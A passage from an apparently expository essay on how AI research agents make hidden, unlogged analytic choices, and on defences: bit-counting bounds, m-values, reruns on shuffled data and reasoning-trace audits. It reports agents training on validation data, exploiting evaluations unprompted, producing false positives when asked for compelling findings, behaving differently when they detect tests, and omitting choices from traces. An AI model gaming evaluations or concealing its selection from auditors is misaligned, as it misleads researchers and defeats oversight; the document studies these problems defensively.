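How much the description must explain depends on what the referee already knows. "Train with momentum 0.9" is enough, because the technique is older than ImageNet. But the description has to explain batch normalization in full, because researchers invented it later and may have adopted it because it did well on such test sets.

Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of this kind for two well-known models, measuring their length at one bit per character of English. They tested the models on 50,000 images and scored an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the model's top five.

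| Model | Measured error | Description length | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 bits | 7.39% |
| ResNet-152, without assuming AlexNet | 4.49% | 729 bits | 8.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 bits | 8.08% |
| DenseNet-264, without assuming AlexNet | 5.29% | 741 bits | 9.55% |

The shorter descriptions assume that the referee knows AlexNet, an earlier model probably developed without the 2012 test data. Counting ten bits per word instead would raise the limit for ResNet-152 from 7.39% to 7.89%. These limits are useful because they stay fairly close to the measured errors despite years of unrecorded choices. A limit based on the model's parameter count or code length would exceed 100%.

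For the reading agent, the description might be "Test Year 5 boys", if the referee already knows the outcome and the usual test. At one bit per character, it takes 16 bits. This is much less than the table's 100 bits, but the threshold would still be 0.05/2¹⁶, or about 8 × 10⁻⁷, and the gap would have to be nearly 16 points. A menu is in effect a code that gives short names to the analyses on it. If the district had numbered the ten subgroups beforehand, the agent would need only to give a number, which takes 3.3 bits and brings the threshold back to 0.005.

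The code used to describe analyses must predate the data. Otherwise, the agent could define "the standard subgroup" to mean Year 5 boys after seeing the table, and could describe any analysis in one word this way. With a code fixed in advance, a more contrived analysis, such as Year 5 boys with attendance above 83%, needs a longer description and so has to meet a stricter threshold, as most readers would want.

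### Research agents with limited feedback

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) applied both ideas to AI agents that design machine-learning models. An agent can fill the role of Rip van Winkle much better than a person can, because researchers can start a fresh copy that remembers nothing of the search.

Their "explorer" agent, which ran on Claude Opus, tested models on eight tasks that included classifying images and predicting text. It could see the training data but not the validation data, which the surrounding software kept outside its workspace. In one experiment, the software reported only whether each new model beat the best one so far, so the explorer's full access log for the validation data was a string of yes-or-no answers that could fit on one line.

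The explorer could submit 50 models and make at most seven improvements. The first model always counts as one, which leaves six to place among the other 49 submissions. This gives about 14 million possible strings of answers, or 24 bits. For the five classification tasks, Bertran, Roth and Wu calculated 95% limits on the error in measured accuracy, ranging from about 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Accuracy on the validation data differed from accuracy on a further untouched holdout by 0 to 1.9 points, always within the limits. On all eight tasks, the models found using one-bit answers matched or slightly beat those of an explorer that received exact scores.

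This is the strongest evidence that a complete access log can support a useful limit on an agent's freedom. The explorer could reason at any length and reject any number of ideas without running them. But the setting was favourable, because each task had thousands of validation examples and the agent needed to know only whether a model was better. In contrast, someone who asks an agent what effect a reading programme had wants it to look at the scores.

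In a second experiment, the explorer received exact scores, and another agent compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A fresh "reproducer" then built a model from only the prompt and the training data. Its model came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 points in the search. One strategy for training a language model changed about 30 settings from their defaults, and it still worked when compressed to 16 tokens but failed at 8.

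The formal guarantee is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, 32 tokens would allow an error of about 20 percentage points, since the formula treats every string of tokens as equally likely. Bertran, Roth and Wu suggest a smaller penalty for prompts that a language model finds probable, but how to do that properly is an open question. The guarantee also covers only the reproducer's model. The match supports the explorer's own result but does not prove a limit on its error.

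To check that the method could fail, they gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the untouched holdout, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. Fresh reproducers couldn't match these scores, even with 128 tokens, so the method flagged all 38 cases. It also flagged 6 of the other 64.

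*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier models exploit an evaluation they are searching against even when no instructions frame the task as an attack, so limits enforced by the surrounding software are safer than a neutral prompt. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which agents can change hypotheses, code and data freely during the search and the researchers evaluate the frozen selections once afterwards. This method doesn't require counting bits, but each fresh holdout can serve only one search.

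These limits on research agents would not hold for a model that had memorised validation examples during training. Bertran, Roth and Wu doubt that this happened in their experiments, because the explorers improved gradually and the reproducers did worse with very short prompts. They concede that this evidence is not conclusive and that data collected after the model's training would be a better test.

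## The case for comparing a result with the analyses that could have been run

Mathematical limits on hidden choices are strict because they have to hold even for an agent that exploits all the freedom it has. Another approach is to compare the agent's result with the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data, regardless of how the agent chose its own. If most of them agree with the reported result, how the agent reached it matters little. Readers have reason to be suspicious if the result is far from nearly all of them, even when the log looks clean. The comparison doesn't require a log, so it also works for papers by human researchers.

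### From the multiverse to the m-value

In 2016, Gelman, Sara Steegen and two colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, which *IPMAN* (2026) traces to the idea of repeating an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes a closely related method, specification-curve analysis, in which researchers define the set of reasonable specifications (complete versions of the analysis), plot the estimates in order, and show which choices led to each.

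A single analyst will list only the alternative analyses that occur to them, and recruiting many analysts takes a lot of work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that one project that did so took roughly 27 person-years.

Miao and colleagues use agents for this work and reduce the curve to one number, the m-value. It is the probability that an analysis drawn from a stated distribution of acceptable analyses gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Let D be the dataset, A an analysis drawn from the distribution Π, T(D, A) its result, and t₀ the reported result. Then

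m = 2 × the smaller of Pr[T(D, A) ≤ t₀] and Pr[T(D, A) ≥ t₀]

The doubling allows for results that are extreme in either direction, as in a two-sided p-value. An m-value differs from a p-value in being a probability over analyses of one fixed dataset, rather than over datasets under one fixed analysis.

The reading trial is small enough to work out by hand. Dividing each of the ten printed differences by the standard error of 3.2 points gives these t-statistics, in order:

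−1.30, −1.11, −0.82, −0.57, −0.28, 0.13, 0.38, 0.63, 1.04, **2.25**

The last is for Year 5 boys. If Π gives each subgroup the same chance, one analysis in ten produces a result of 2.25 or more, so m = 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. This is the lowest m-value possible with ten equally likely analyses. If Year 5 boys had gained 20 points instead of 7.1, m would still be 0.2, because it depends only on the result's rank. The m-value therefore can't replace the p-value, and Miao and colleagues intend the two to be read together.

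The answer also depends on Π. Most analysts would probably compare all 400 pupils, which gives a t-statistic of about 0.1.

| How other analysts would choose | Share who would test Year 5 boys | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| All pick a subgroup at random | 10% | 0.20 |
| Half compare all 400 pupils, the rest pick a subgroup at random | 5% | 0.10 |
| 80% compare all 400 pupils, the rest pick a subgroup at random | 2% | 0.04 |

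The scores and the report are the same in every row, so whether the finding looks unusual depends on what one believes other analysts do.

Miao and colleagues prove that the m-value is calibrated, meaning that if the reported analysis is a random draw from Π, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, among 1,000 different results, the 25 lowest and the 25 highest have m-values of 0.05 or less, so a random draw has a 5% chance of being one of them. The proof assumes nothing about whether the effect exists. An m-value below 0.05 is evidence that the reported analysis wasn't a random draw from Π, but it is little evidence about whether the programme works.

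### How agents supply the other analyses

Miao and colleagues estimate Π with a method they call the Agentic Bootstrap. They used it to study whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Forty-two human teams with a stated view on immigration had already studied this question using the same survey data.

1. A language model reads the question and a description of the data, and writes short personas for the analysts. Here they were a scientist who favours tougher immigration laws, one who favours looser laws, and one with no stated view.
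2. Each persona goes to 20 separate agents. Every agent fits 100 models in ten rounds and sees its earlier results before each new round. Its instructions tell it to vary seven things, including the outcome, the measure of immigration, the countries and the control variables.
3. The software logs every model the agents fit, whether or not an agent would have reported it.
4. A reviewer agent, built on another company's model, rejects any analysis with an error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate.
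5. The remaining results form the reference distribution. The m-value of any reported result is twice the share of them that lie at least as far out on the same side.

The 60 agents produced over 6,000 specifications for about $100, and 4,392 remained after the review. The estimate was negative in 71% of these. The middle 95% of Z-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one without a major error in either analysis. The corresponding range of effect sizes was about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's 95% confidence interval, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

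Miao and colleagues then placed 897 human analyses on this distribution. If the human teams had drawn their analyses from it at random, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human analyses had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' analyses. One analysis had a Z-statistic of −12.2, which would give it a tiny p-value, and an m-value of 0.03.

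Miao and colleagues consider these figures consistent with substantial selective reporting. A more innocent explanation is that people and agents have different habits. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. A team that always uses an unusual model, whatever the result, can get a small m-value without selecting anything.

### How far the reference distribution can be trusted

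The m-value's most obvious weakness is that someone can change it without touching the data or the reported analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an "extremely anti-immigration" persona could fill the negative end of the distribution and make an unusual negative result look ordinary. Miao and colleagues accept that the m-value depends on the agents, personas and prompts. They reply that it is always relative to a declared distribution, so researchers should fix the protocol and publish it with the result.

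They also rebuilt the distribution with a second agent system, Codex with GPT-5.4. The m-values of the human analyses had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original ones, and the two systems gave the same verdict on whether m was below 0.05 in 93% of cases. This is encouraging, but a high rank correlation doesn't show that the two distributions have the same spread. If the second system's results had the same centre but twice the spread, and both distributions were symmetric, the human analyses would keep the same ranking while their m-values rose. The agreement on verdicts is a better check of the spread, but only 13.5% of the analyses originally fell below 0.05, so a method that never flagged anything would have matched 86.5% of the verdicts.

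Newer models may give a different distribution. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona design with two newer models, the personas no longer made the agents' conclusions diverge. If personas stop having this effect, adding more will do little to widen the range of analyses.

How the agents search also affects the distribution of results. In the Agentic Bootstrap, an agent whose first ten results are unfavorable can run more analyses, and all of them count as analyses that could have been run. This puts more results in the tails and makes a selectively reported result look less unusual. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which covers 324 papers, avoids this problem by having an agent fix the grid of specifications before any agent estimates an alternative. The agents that prepare the data are not allowed to regress an outcome on the treatment.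 However, the grid contains only the specifications an agent thought of in advance.

Agents may also share blind spots. Balaji and colleagues note that the seven kinds of choice in the instructions constrained the agents more than other studies do. If no agent considers an important exclusion, 4,392 analyses will not show that it matters, and a second system trained on much of the same text may miss it too.

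A typical result can still be wrong. The human and AI reviewers in the immigration study were told not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same survey would share. That is sensible for comparing analysts. But suppose countries with many immigrants differ from others in some way that the data don't record and that also affects support for welfare. Every analysis would then be biased in the same direction, and the most biased estimates could have unremarkable m-values.

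A more basic objection, from the psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad, is that an uncurated multiverse mixes analyses that are not equivalent. In the reading trial, the test on all 400 pupils and the test on Year 5 boys answer different questions. If the programme helps only older boys, the result for Year 5 boys should be extreme, and averaging over the alternatives would hide a correct finding. Other alternatives are worse analyses. *IPMAN* cites a critique by Auspurg of a study that overstated the uncertainty because many of its 3.6 billion specifications were poorly justified.

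The review is Miao and colleagues' main defence against bad analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* similarly uses a rubric to screen specifications for validity instead of averaging good and bad ones. This screening depends on reliable reviewers, though. On a sample of 40 analyses from the agents' final reports, the AI reviewer agreed with the majority of three human experts on 28. The experts agreed with one another only modestly, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

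Screening also doesn't make the analyses equivalent. Reviewers were instructed to accept a different defensible measure, sample or model, and the outcomes ranged from government support for housing to health care for the sick. Analyses that used the share of immigrants in the population leaned strongly towards negative results, while those that used migration flows leaned towards positive ones. Share and flow may both be defensible measures of the same thing, or they may address different questions.

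In one check, Miao and colleagues fixed both measures in advance, and agents with opposing personas still reached different conclusions. This is the better reply to Del Giudice and Gangestad, because it shows disagreement even when everyone estimates the same quantity. Their objection still applies to the published m-values, though, because the reference distribution behind them includes all the outcomes and measures. A district that wanted an m-value for Year 5 boys would do better to keep the group fixed and vary only the exclusions, control variables and models. But then the m-value could not reveal that the agent had picked the group because of its scores.

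### Running the same agent on data without an effect

In the reading trial, the m-value also can't distinguish agent A, which always tests Year 5 boys, from agent B, which tests the largest gap. Both agents reported the same result from the same scores, so they get the same m-value. To tell them apart, the district has to vary the data and keep the agent fixed.

A selection rule that exists only in a model's weights can be sampled, even though nobody can read it. The district's data manager shuffles the programme labels several times to remove any effect, as in the blind analysis. A fresh copy of the agent receives each shuffled file with the original request and does the whole job again, including any looking, reasoning and rejecting it does without running code. The share of shuffled files on which the agent reports an effect estimates its false-positive rate. This rate reflects the unlogged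 choices because the agent makes them anew each time, so nobody has to identify them.

With 100 shuffled files, agent B would report an effect on about 40, give or take ten, and agent A on about five, give or take four. The test would cost $168 at the $1.68 per agent run that Miao and colleagues paid. It would also show that B reports p ≤ 0.03 on about 26% of the files, so a reported 0.03 from B is no more surprising than a p-value of 0.26 from a planned test.

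Researchers can remove an effect from data in several ways. Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among combinations of country and survey year but left the answers about welfare in place. Gunsilius and colleagues shuffled the treatment in data from two published experiments and, for a third, added a column for a treatment that never took place.

Many datasets have no lottery to shuffle. For these, Gunsilius and colleagues correct the p-value of one reported analysis by measuring how much more often the agent chooses that analysis when it looks good:

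1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports an analysis with p-value u.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples, such as a tenth of the participants, and run the agent's final code on each. This is cheap because it doesn't involve the agent.
3. They sort the subsamples into those where the code gives a p-value of u or less and those where it gives a higher one.
4. They run a fresh agent on subsamples from both groups and record how often it chooses the same analysis. Call these shares a₁ for the favourable subsamples and a₀ for the others.
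5. The corrected p-value is u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

If a₁ equals a₀, the agent's choice doesn't depend on how good the result looks, and the p-value stays the same. A tenth of the pupils in the reading trial would be about four per subgroup, so the district would use shuffled files in step 2. If the programme does nothing, the expected results follow from the two selection rules.

| | Chooses Year 5 boys when their p ≤ 0.03 | Chooses them otherwise | Corrected p-value |
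|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 0.03 |
| Agent B | 88% | 7.6% | 0.26 |

Repeated runs therefore separate the two agents, which their logs could not.

Gunsilius and colleagues compared the two approaches on the agent that had tried six welfare questions and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate. Of 811 analyses that agents with various personas considered, about 12% had a result at least as negative, which gave an m-value of 0.23. By that standard, the result was not extreme. But the agent had selected it: fresh agents chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and only 32 of 500 others. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the result remained significant.

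They also show how poorly correcting for a count of tests can work by comparison. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and corrected its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the correction based on repeated runs gave 0.053. In 200 runs on shuffled data, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252 tests. The agent and its instructions were the same throughout, so the count depended on the data.

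To test their correction, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated job-support trials in which the programme had no effect. GPT-6-Luna, asked for a compelling finding, reported p ≤ 0.05 on 97 of 99 datasets. The corrected test found an effect on five, about as many as expected from a valid test at the 5% level. The correction also makes real effects easier to miss. When the researchers added an effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time. For a larger effect, the detection rates were 99% for the planned test and 88% for the corrected one.

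### Conditions for a fair rerun

A rerun samples the original agent's selection rule only if it uses the same model, prompt, tools, settings and memory. If the original agent started with notes from last year's trial, each rerun needs those notes but must not have notes from the other reruns. Gunsilius and colleagues start every rerun from an identical copy of the agent's workspace, with no access to other folders. Rerunning the same agent becomes impossible once the provider changes or withdraws the model, so a journal that wants the test should ask for it at submission.

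The prompt also has to be independent of the data. If the prompt contains a hint from someone who has seen the scores, every rerun includes the same hint, so the reruns don't account for that person's own selection.

The agent must treat the altered data as real, since an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents noticed when the codebook didn't match the subsample and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers therefore updated the numbers in the codebook for every subsample. They also drew participants without replacement, because duplicated rows would reveal that the data had been altered.

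The correction requires the agent to choose the same analysis reasonably often when it is rerun. In the simulated trials, it did so on only 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 datasets, none of the 640 reruns matched the original analysis, so the method gave no estimate. A narrower question would help, as would simply measuring the false-positive rate on shuffled files, which doesn't require matches. The correction also relies on agents describing their own analyses accurately, and on favourable results affecting their choices similarly in small samples and in the full one.

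Reruns can't detect selection that happened before the agent's first run. Suppose researchers searched these same scores last year and published the gain among Year 5 boys, and the model was trained on their paper. The agent would then test Year 5 boys on every shuffled file, like agent A, and the formula would not correct its p-value even though the choice came from the data. Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the three published studies they used by renaming variables and changing dates, then searched the logs of 24,542 sessions for the studies' authors and titles and found no mention of them. That makes recall less likely, but a model can use a paper from its training data without naming it.

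## What an agent can know before it runs an analysis

If an agent has no idea how analyses will turn out, it can reject any number of them in its reasoning without affecting the p-value of the one it runs. Real selection is therefore missing from a run log only when the agent can foresee results. The agent may have looked at a summary of the data, may remember results from its training, or may forecast them from what it knows about similar studies. A safeguard that works against one of these sources of foresight can fail against another.

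### Looking at a table or chart

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, measured how often people draw false conclusions when they explore data by eye. They gave 28 students a tool for drawing bar charts and heat maps, a dataset about shopping or sleep, and up to 15 minutes to write down any reliable observations. The researchers had generated the data, with 300 or 1,000 records, so they knew which variables were related. More than 60% of the students' observations were false. On average, each student reported 3.25 patterns that weren't real, but students almost never denied a real one.

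Reading a chart works like a test because the viewer compares it with how they imagine it would look if there were no real pattern. If the chart looks different enough, the viewer reports a finding. Otherwise they move on, and nobody records the comparison.

Zgraggen and colleagues looked for these missing comparisons by tracking the students' eye movements and then reviewing a video of each session with the student. They found 620 comparisons that the students had made but not reported, in addition to the 155 observations the students had written down.

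The researchers then converted the observations into significance tests, first testing the 155 reported observations on the same data with a standard correction for the number of tests. On average, 11% of the findings that passed were false, about twice the 5% target. When the researchers included the 620 unreported comparisons in the correction, the figure fell to around 5 or 6%, about as low as when they tested the observations on fresh data. The first correction was too weak because it left out the charts the students had dismissed at a glance.

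These error rates may not carry over to agents. *Odds and insights* notes that the size of the problem probably depends on people's incentives and on how charts represent uncertainty. An agent may also judge a printed number better than a student judges the height of a bar. But an agent that judges differences accurately can also choose more effectively which tests to run. In the reading trial, a difference must be at least about 6.2 points to be significant, and only one of the ten in entry 2 is that large. The reading agent could therefore tell how all ten tests would turn out before it ran the one in entry 3.

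For an agent, an access log can partly replace an eye tracker. It shows that ten differences entered the context, but not what the agent did with them. The agent could have compared each one with zero, compared all 45 pairs, or compared the boys with the girls. Since nobody can count these comparisons reliably, it is safer to withhold the real differences until the agent has chosen its analysis. The district can require a written plan before the agent sees the table, give the agent a scrambled copy of the file, or use scores from new pupils.

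### How much arithmetic a table requires

The reading agent needed hardly any arithmetic, because it only had to find the largest of ten numbers and compare it with a threshold. Some choices of model are almost as easy to foresee. Suppose an agent is studying immigration and support for the welfare state, and it prints these invented correlations between countries:

| | Support for welfare | Immigration |
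|---|---|---|
| Immigration | −0.20 | |
| National income | −0.40 | 0.60 |

A regression on immigration alone would give a negative estimate of −0.20 standard deviations. If the agent also controls for national income, the estimate becomes

(−0.20 − (−0.40 × 0.60)) / (1 − 0.60²) = 0.04 / 0.64 = 0.06

The sign has changed from negative to positive. The agent can foresee this just by multiplying 0.40 by 0.60 and noticing that the product is larger than 0.20. It can then add income "to deal with confounding" if it wants a positive estimate, or leave income out if it wants a negative one. Either way, the run log would contain the correlations and one regression.

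A model can answer a simple sum directly or write out the steps in its reasoning. The run log contains neither, and a reader of the reasoning trace will see the sum only if the model wrote it down.

A summary also limits what the agent can work out. With ten control variables, the same calculation requires solving a system of ten equations, which is much harder without running code. And the agent can't use the ten averages in the reading trial to calculate what happens if it leaves out pupils with low attendance, because the averages don't contain that information. From a short table, an agent can predict the results for subgroups and simple models far better than the effects of exclusions.

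Earlier runs can fill some of these gaps. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested how well models predict the gains from research interventions they haven't seen tried. Giving a model the records of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its ranking of the interventions and the true ranking by 0.27 on average. In all five settings, the model also predicted better than two standard statistical methods. An agent that has logged several analyses may therefore have a fair idea of what the next few would show, and can skip those whose results it expects to dislike.

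### Remembering published results

Some pilot agents recalled the published findings on football referees instead of analysing the file. An auditor can easily catch this mistake by comparing the report with the transcript, because no output in the transcript produced the recalled numbers.

An agent would pass this check if it used its memory only to choose an analysis and then ran that analysis properly. This could easily happen with the referee data, in which 20 of 29 human teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. A model that has learned about the project has this information before it opens the file, and its memory may also include which choices led to which result.

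Bertran and colleagues judged the risk for each dataset by whether its headline findings were likely to be in training data. This method can miss other knowledge a model has about the data. One of their low-risk questions, about television news and political views, uses American election surveys that go back to 1948. A model's training data could have included a lot about how the variables in those surveys are related without including this question.

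Researchers can check whether a model has memorized a dataset by giving it the first few rows and asking for the next ones. If the model reproduces them exactly, it was almost certainly trained on the file. If it can't, that is much weaker evidence that it wasn't trained on the data, because a model might retain a finding, such as that older boys gained most, without being able to reproduce any scores.

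Researchers can also ask a model whether it recalls a result. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast the results of economics experiments and told them to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers in her sample, all released after the cutoffs of the models she tested on them. The models did recognise some results from papers she had excluded because the findings were already public. Asking can therefore detect some recall, but it doesn't show how many recalled results the models failed to report.

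Whether a memory does any harm depends on which data it comes from. An agent that remembers an earlier trial with other pupils has background knowledge, as any good researcher would. If the programme has no effect, chance will produce different gaps among the new pupils, so a test of Year 5 boys will have its usual false-positive rate of 5%.

The problem arises when the memory comes from the same scores. If researchers found the gap among Year 5 boys last year by searching these scores, a model trained on their paper could plan to test that group and register the plan before it received the file. The plan's date would be genuine, the run log would contain one test, and the access log would have no entries before the plan. The false-positive rate would still be 40.1%, the same as for agent B, because the researchers picked the group by searching these scores.

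Scrambling the programme labels wouldn't help either. The agent could ignore the scrambled scores and name Year 5 boys from memory, and its script would then return p = 0.03 on the real file. The limits based on counting bits fail for the same reason. Data from new pupils solves the problem, because the chance gaps in last year's scores won't help predict this year's.

### Forecasting new results

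Models can also predict results that were unpublished when they were trained. Vivalt gave them the preregistrations and analysis plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the size of each effect, including effects on subgroups, without web access or other tools. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that always predicted the average effect in the other papers.

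Vivalt also asked the models for an interval that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the interval contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. The models gave wider intervals for effects that turned out harder to predict, so an agent could tell roughly which of its forecasts to trust. However, the sample favours studies with detailed plans, which Vivalt acknowledges may be the easiest to forecast.

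Results from survey experiments are similar. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 simulated the participants in 70 preregistered experiments with 469 effects. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including those from studies that were not public at its training cutoff. An earlier working paper by the same team, *AI Forecasting*, reported an overall correlation of 0.85. The predictions systematically overestimated the size of effects, but this would hardly hinder an agent that only needs to predict which outcome will show the largest effect. The correlations were lower on a second set of 15 very large studies.

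Training can improve this ability. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. This made the models' predictions more accurate, even for studies outside the training data.

Laboratory results are harder to predict. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to eight hours, web access and a graphics processor to rank experiments by outcome, such as chemical reactions by yield. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 agent configurations did significantly better than chance. But scores were low among the configurations that completed at least nine tasks, with averages from 0.21 to 0.41.

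Scores varied widely between the outcomes behind these averages. Every configuration scored at least 0.89 when the agents ranked battery electrolytes by how well they conduct, but none scored above 0.07 when they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand. On the larger set of public tasks, GPT-6 Astra typically ran almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium, but didn't score higher. If an agent can foresee a result at all, a short paragraph of reasoning may be enough to do it.

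Developers also have a reason to want this skill. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement about experiments, notes that a researcher who can predict an experiment's outcome doesn't need to run it, which saves computing power for the uncertain ones. It asked models to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments. Their error was halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the minimum that random variation allows. An agent that gets better at this will run fewer experiments and leave a shorter log, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

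### When a forecast distorts the result

A forecast doesn't affect a p-value the way looking at the data does. If the reading programme does nothing, a perfect forecaster would predict zero for all ten subgroups. It couldn't know that Year 5 boys would come out 7.1 points ahead, because that gap came from the lottery. Its choice would be unrelated to the chance variation in the scores, so the test's false-positive rate would stay at 5% whether or not anyone recorded the choice.

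A forecast can still influence what the district learns. Suppose the agent expects the programme to improve comprehension but not reading speed. It could register comprehension as the only outcome and report a real improvement, and the district would never find out that speed had stayed the same.

The risk is greater in studies without a lottery, where the choice of measure can decide the answer. An agent that expects the share of immigrants and migration flows to give opposite answers, as they tended to in the study by Miao and colleagues, could register whichever measure suits its sponsor before it receives any data. If the difference comes from the measures rather than chance, the registered measure would give the same sign in a new survey. Readers would have to compare the result with those of other acceptable analyses to notice how much it depended on the measure.

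| What the agent uses | Log that shows it | Plan dated before access | Choosing on a scrambled copy | New data, collected after the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of these data | Access log, and the run log if code printed it | Works | Works | Works |
| Memory of results from these data | Neither | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Forecast from other studies | Neither | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |

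An agent cannot remember a dataset created after its model was trained, but it can still look at the data before choosing an analysis and make predictions about it.

In *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a post on Gelman's blog, Jessica suggests combining several agents with different roles and different access to the data. One agent could choose the analysis from the codebook while another handles the scores. This would keep the first agent from seeing the scores, but two copies of the same model would share the same memories and make much the same forecasts. Even different models may not be independent enough. Tu and colleagues found that different agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another, but only 0.33 with the measured results.

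### Comparing real, scrambled and new data

An experiment could show how much agents rely on each kind of foresight. Researchers would give fresh copies of an agent the same request with three kinds of data: the real file, versions with the programme labels scrambled within each subgroup, and scores collected from new pupils after the model's training. They would record how often the agents chose Year 5 boys.

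Each agent's expected results follow from how it chooses. The percentages are averages over many files, and those in the first two rows hold if the programme has no effect.

| How the agent chooses | Real file | Scrambled copies | New pupils | Average gap among new Year 5 boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests the largest gap in the table | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Remembers last year's chance finding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
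| Correctly forecasts a real effect | 100% | 100% | 100% | The true effect |

Scrambled copies are enough to identify an agent that relies on looking at the scores. They can't distinguish memory from forecasting, because in both cases the agent chooses Year 5 boys whatever the file contains. The new pupils' scores can distinguish the two, since a real effect will appear again and a chance finding won't. An easier check is to repeat the experiment with a model trained before last year's result became public. If that model also chooses Year 5 boys without seeing any scores, its choice can't come from memory of the result.

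Scrambled files take almost no effort to make, but scores from new pupils take a year to collect, and a test on a single group of 40 would often miss a real effect. The researchers would need several new cohorts, or a subject in which they could collect new data in less than a year.

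## Whether the written reasoning contains the choices

The only record of why the reading agent chose Year 5 boys is the paragraph in its reasoning trace. If agents always wrote such paragraphs, truthfully and in full, anyone who kept the traces could see which analyses an agent had rejected and why. The traces would then supply much of what the run log omits, though they still would not show what the agent would have done with other scores.

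The trace an auditor receives may omit a choice because the agent never wrote it down. The agent may also have given a misleading reason for the choice, or described it accurately in text that nobody kept. Better record-keeping solves only the last of these problems.

### Two readings of one estimate

Miao and colleagues quote two agents that interpreted similar negative estimates in opposite ways. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs treated its estimates as a finding, reporting −0.0020 for health care without control variables and −0.0007 with controls for individual characteristics. The agent with pro-immigration beliefs called its estimates "small, mostly negative and non-significant" and attributed them to differences between countries. It decided to add fixed effects for country and survey wave so that its next models would compare each country with itself over time.

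An auditor can see from these passages that the second agent had seen a negative estimate before it changed its model, so it can't present the new model as one it had planned from the start. The auditor can also judge the agent's reason for the change. Fixed effects are a reasonable choice because countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways. The first agent's estimate shrank by about two-thirds when the agent added controls, which can be a sign of confounding, but the agent doesn't comment on this in the passage.

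The auditor could not tell whether the second agent would have worried about confounding if the estimate had been positive, because the passage would read the same either way. Without knowing that, the auditor could not judge whether the agent treated the evidence evenly. Two passages also don't show that the beliefs in the prompts made the difference, since two agents with the same prompt might also have disagreed. Miao and colleagues could link the beliefs to the results because they ran 20 agents for each set of beliefs, whereas an auditor usually has only one trace. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round of modelling and diverged over the next nine.

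These agents had also run the regressions they were discussing. If an agent rejects an analysis it never ran, the auditor has no output to compare with the agent's explanation.

### Decisions in the code and in the report

Balaji and colleagues used language models to pick out the lines of a script that carry out a decision and to split the report into claims, so they could match the code with the prose.

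Agents' reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in the code, and human teams' reports mentioned about 53%. When a report mentioned a decision, the description matched the code 92% of the time for agents and 85% for humans. The human figures come from only 19 teams.

Only 7 to 9% of decisions were "silent", meaning they went entirely unmentioned. The report probably mentions the other missing decisions, but too vaguely for a reader without the code to recover them. The silent share roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues replaced Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet as the reader, and they have not established which model's reading is more accurate.

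All these figures compare reports with code, not an agent's reasoning with the options it never ran. The reading agent's choice of subgroup would get a perfect score, because its code selects Year 5 boys and its report mentions them. The test on all 400 pupils isn't in the code, so leaving it out of the report wouldn't count as an omission. Agents could omit from their reports nearly every analysis they reject in their reasoning without raising the silent share.

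### Whether models write down what influenced them

Researchers can test whether a trace contains the real influences on an answer by adding an influence and looking for it in the trace. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a complete trace would mention the hint.

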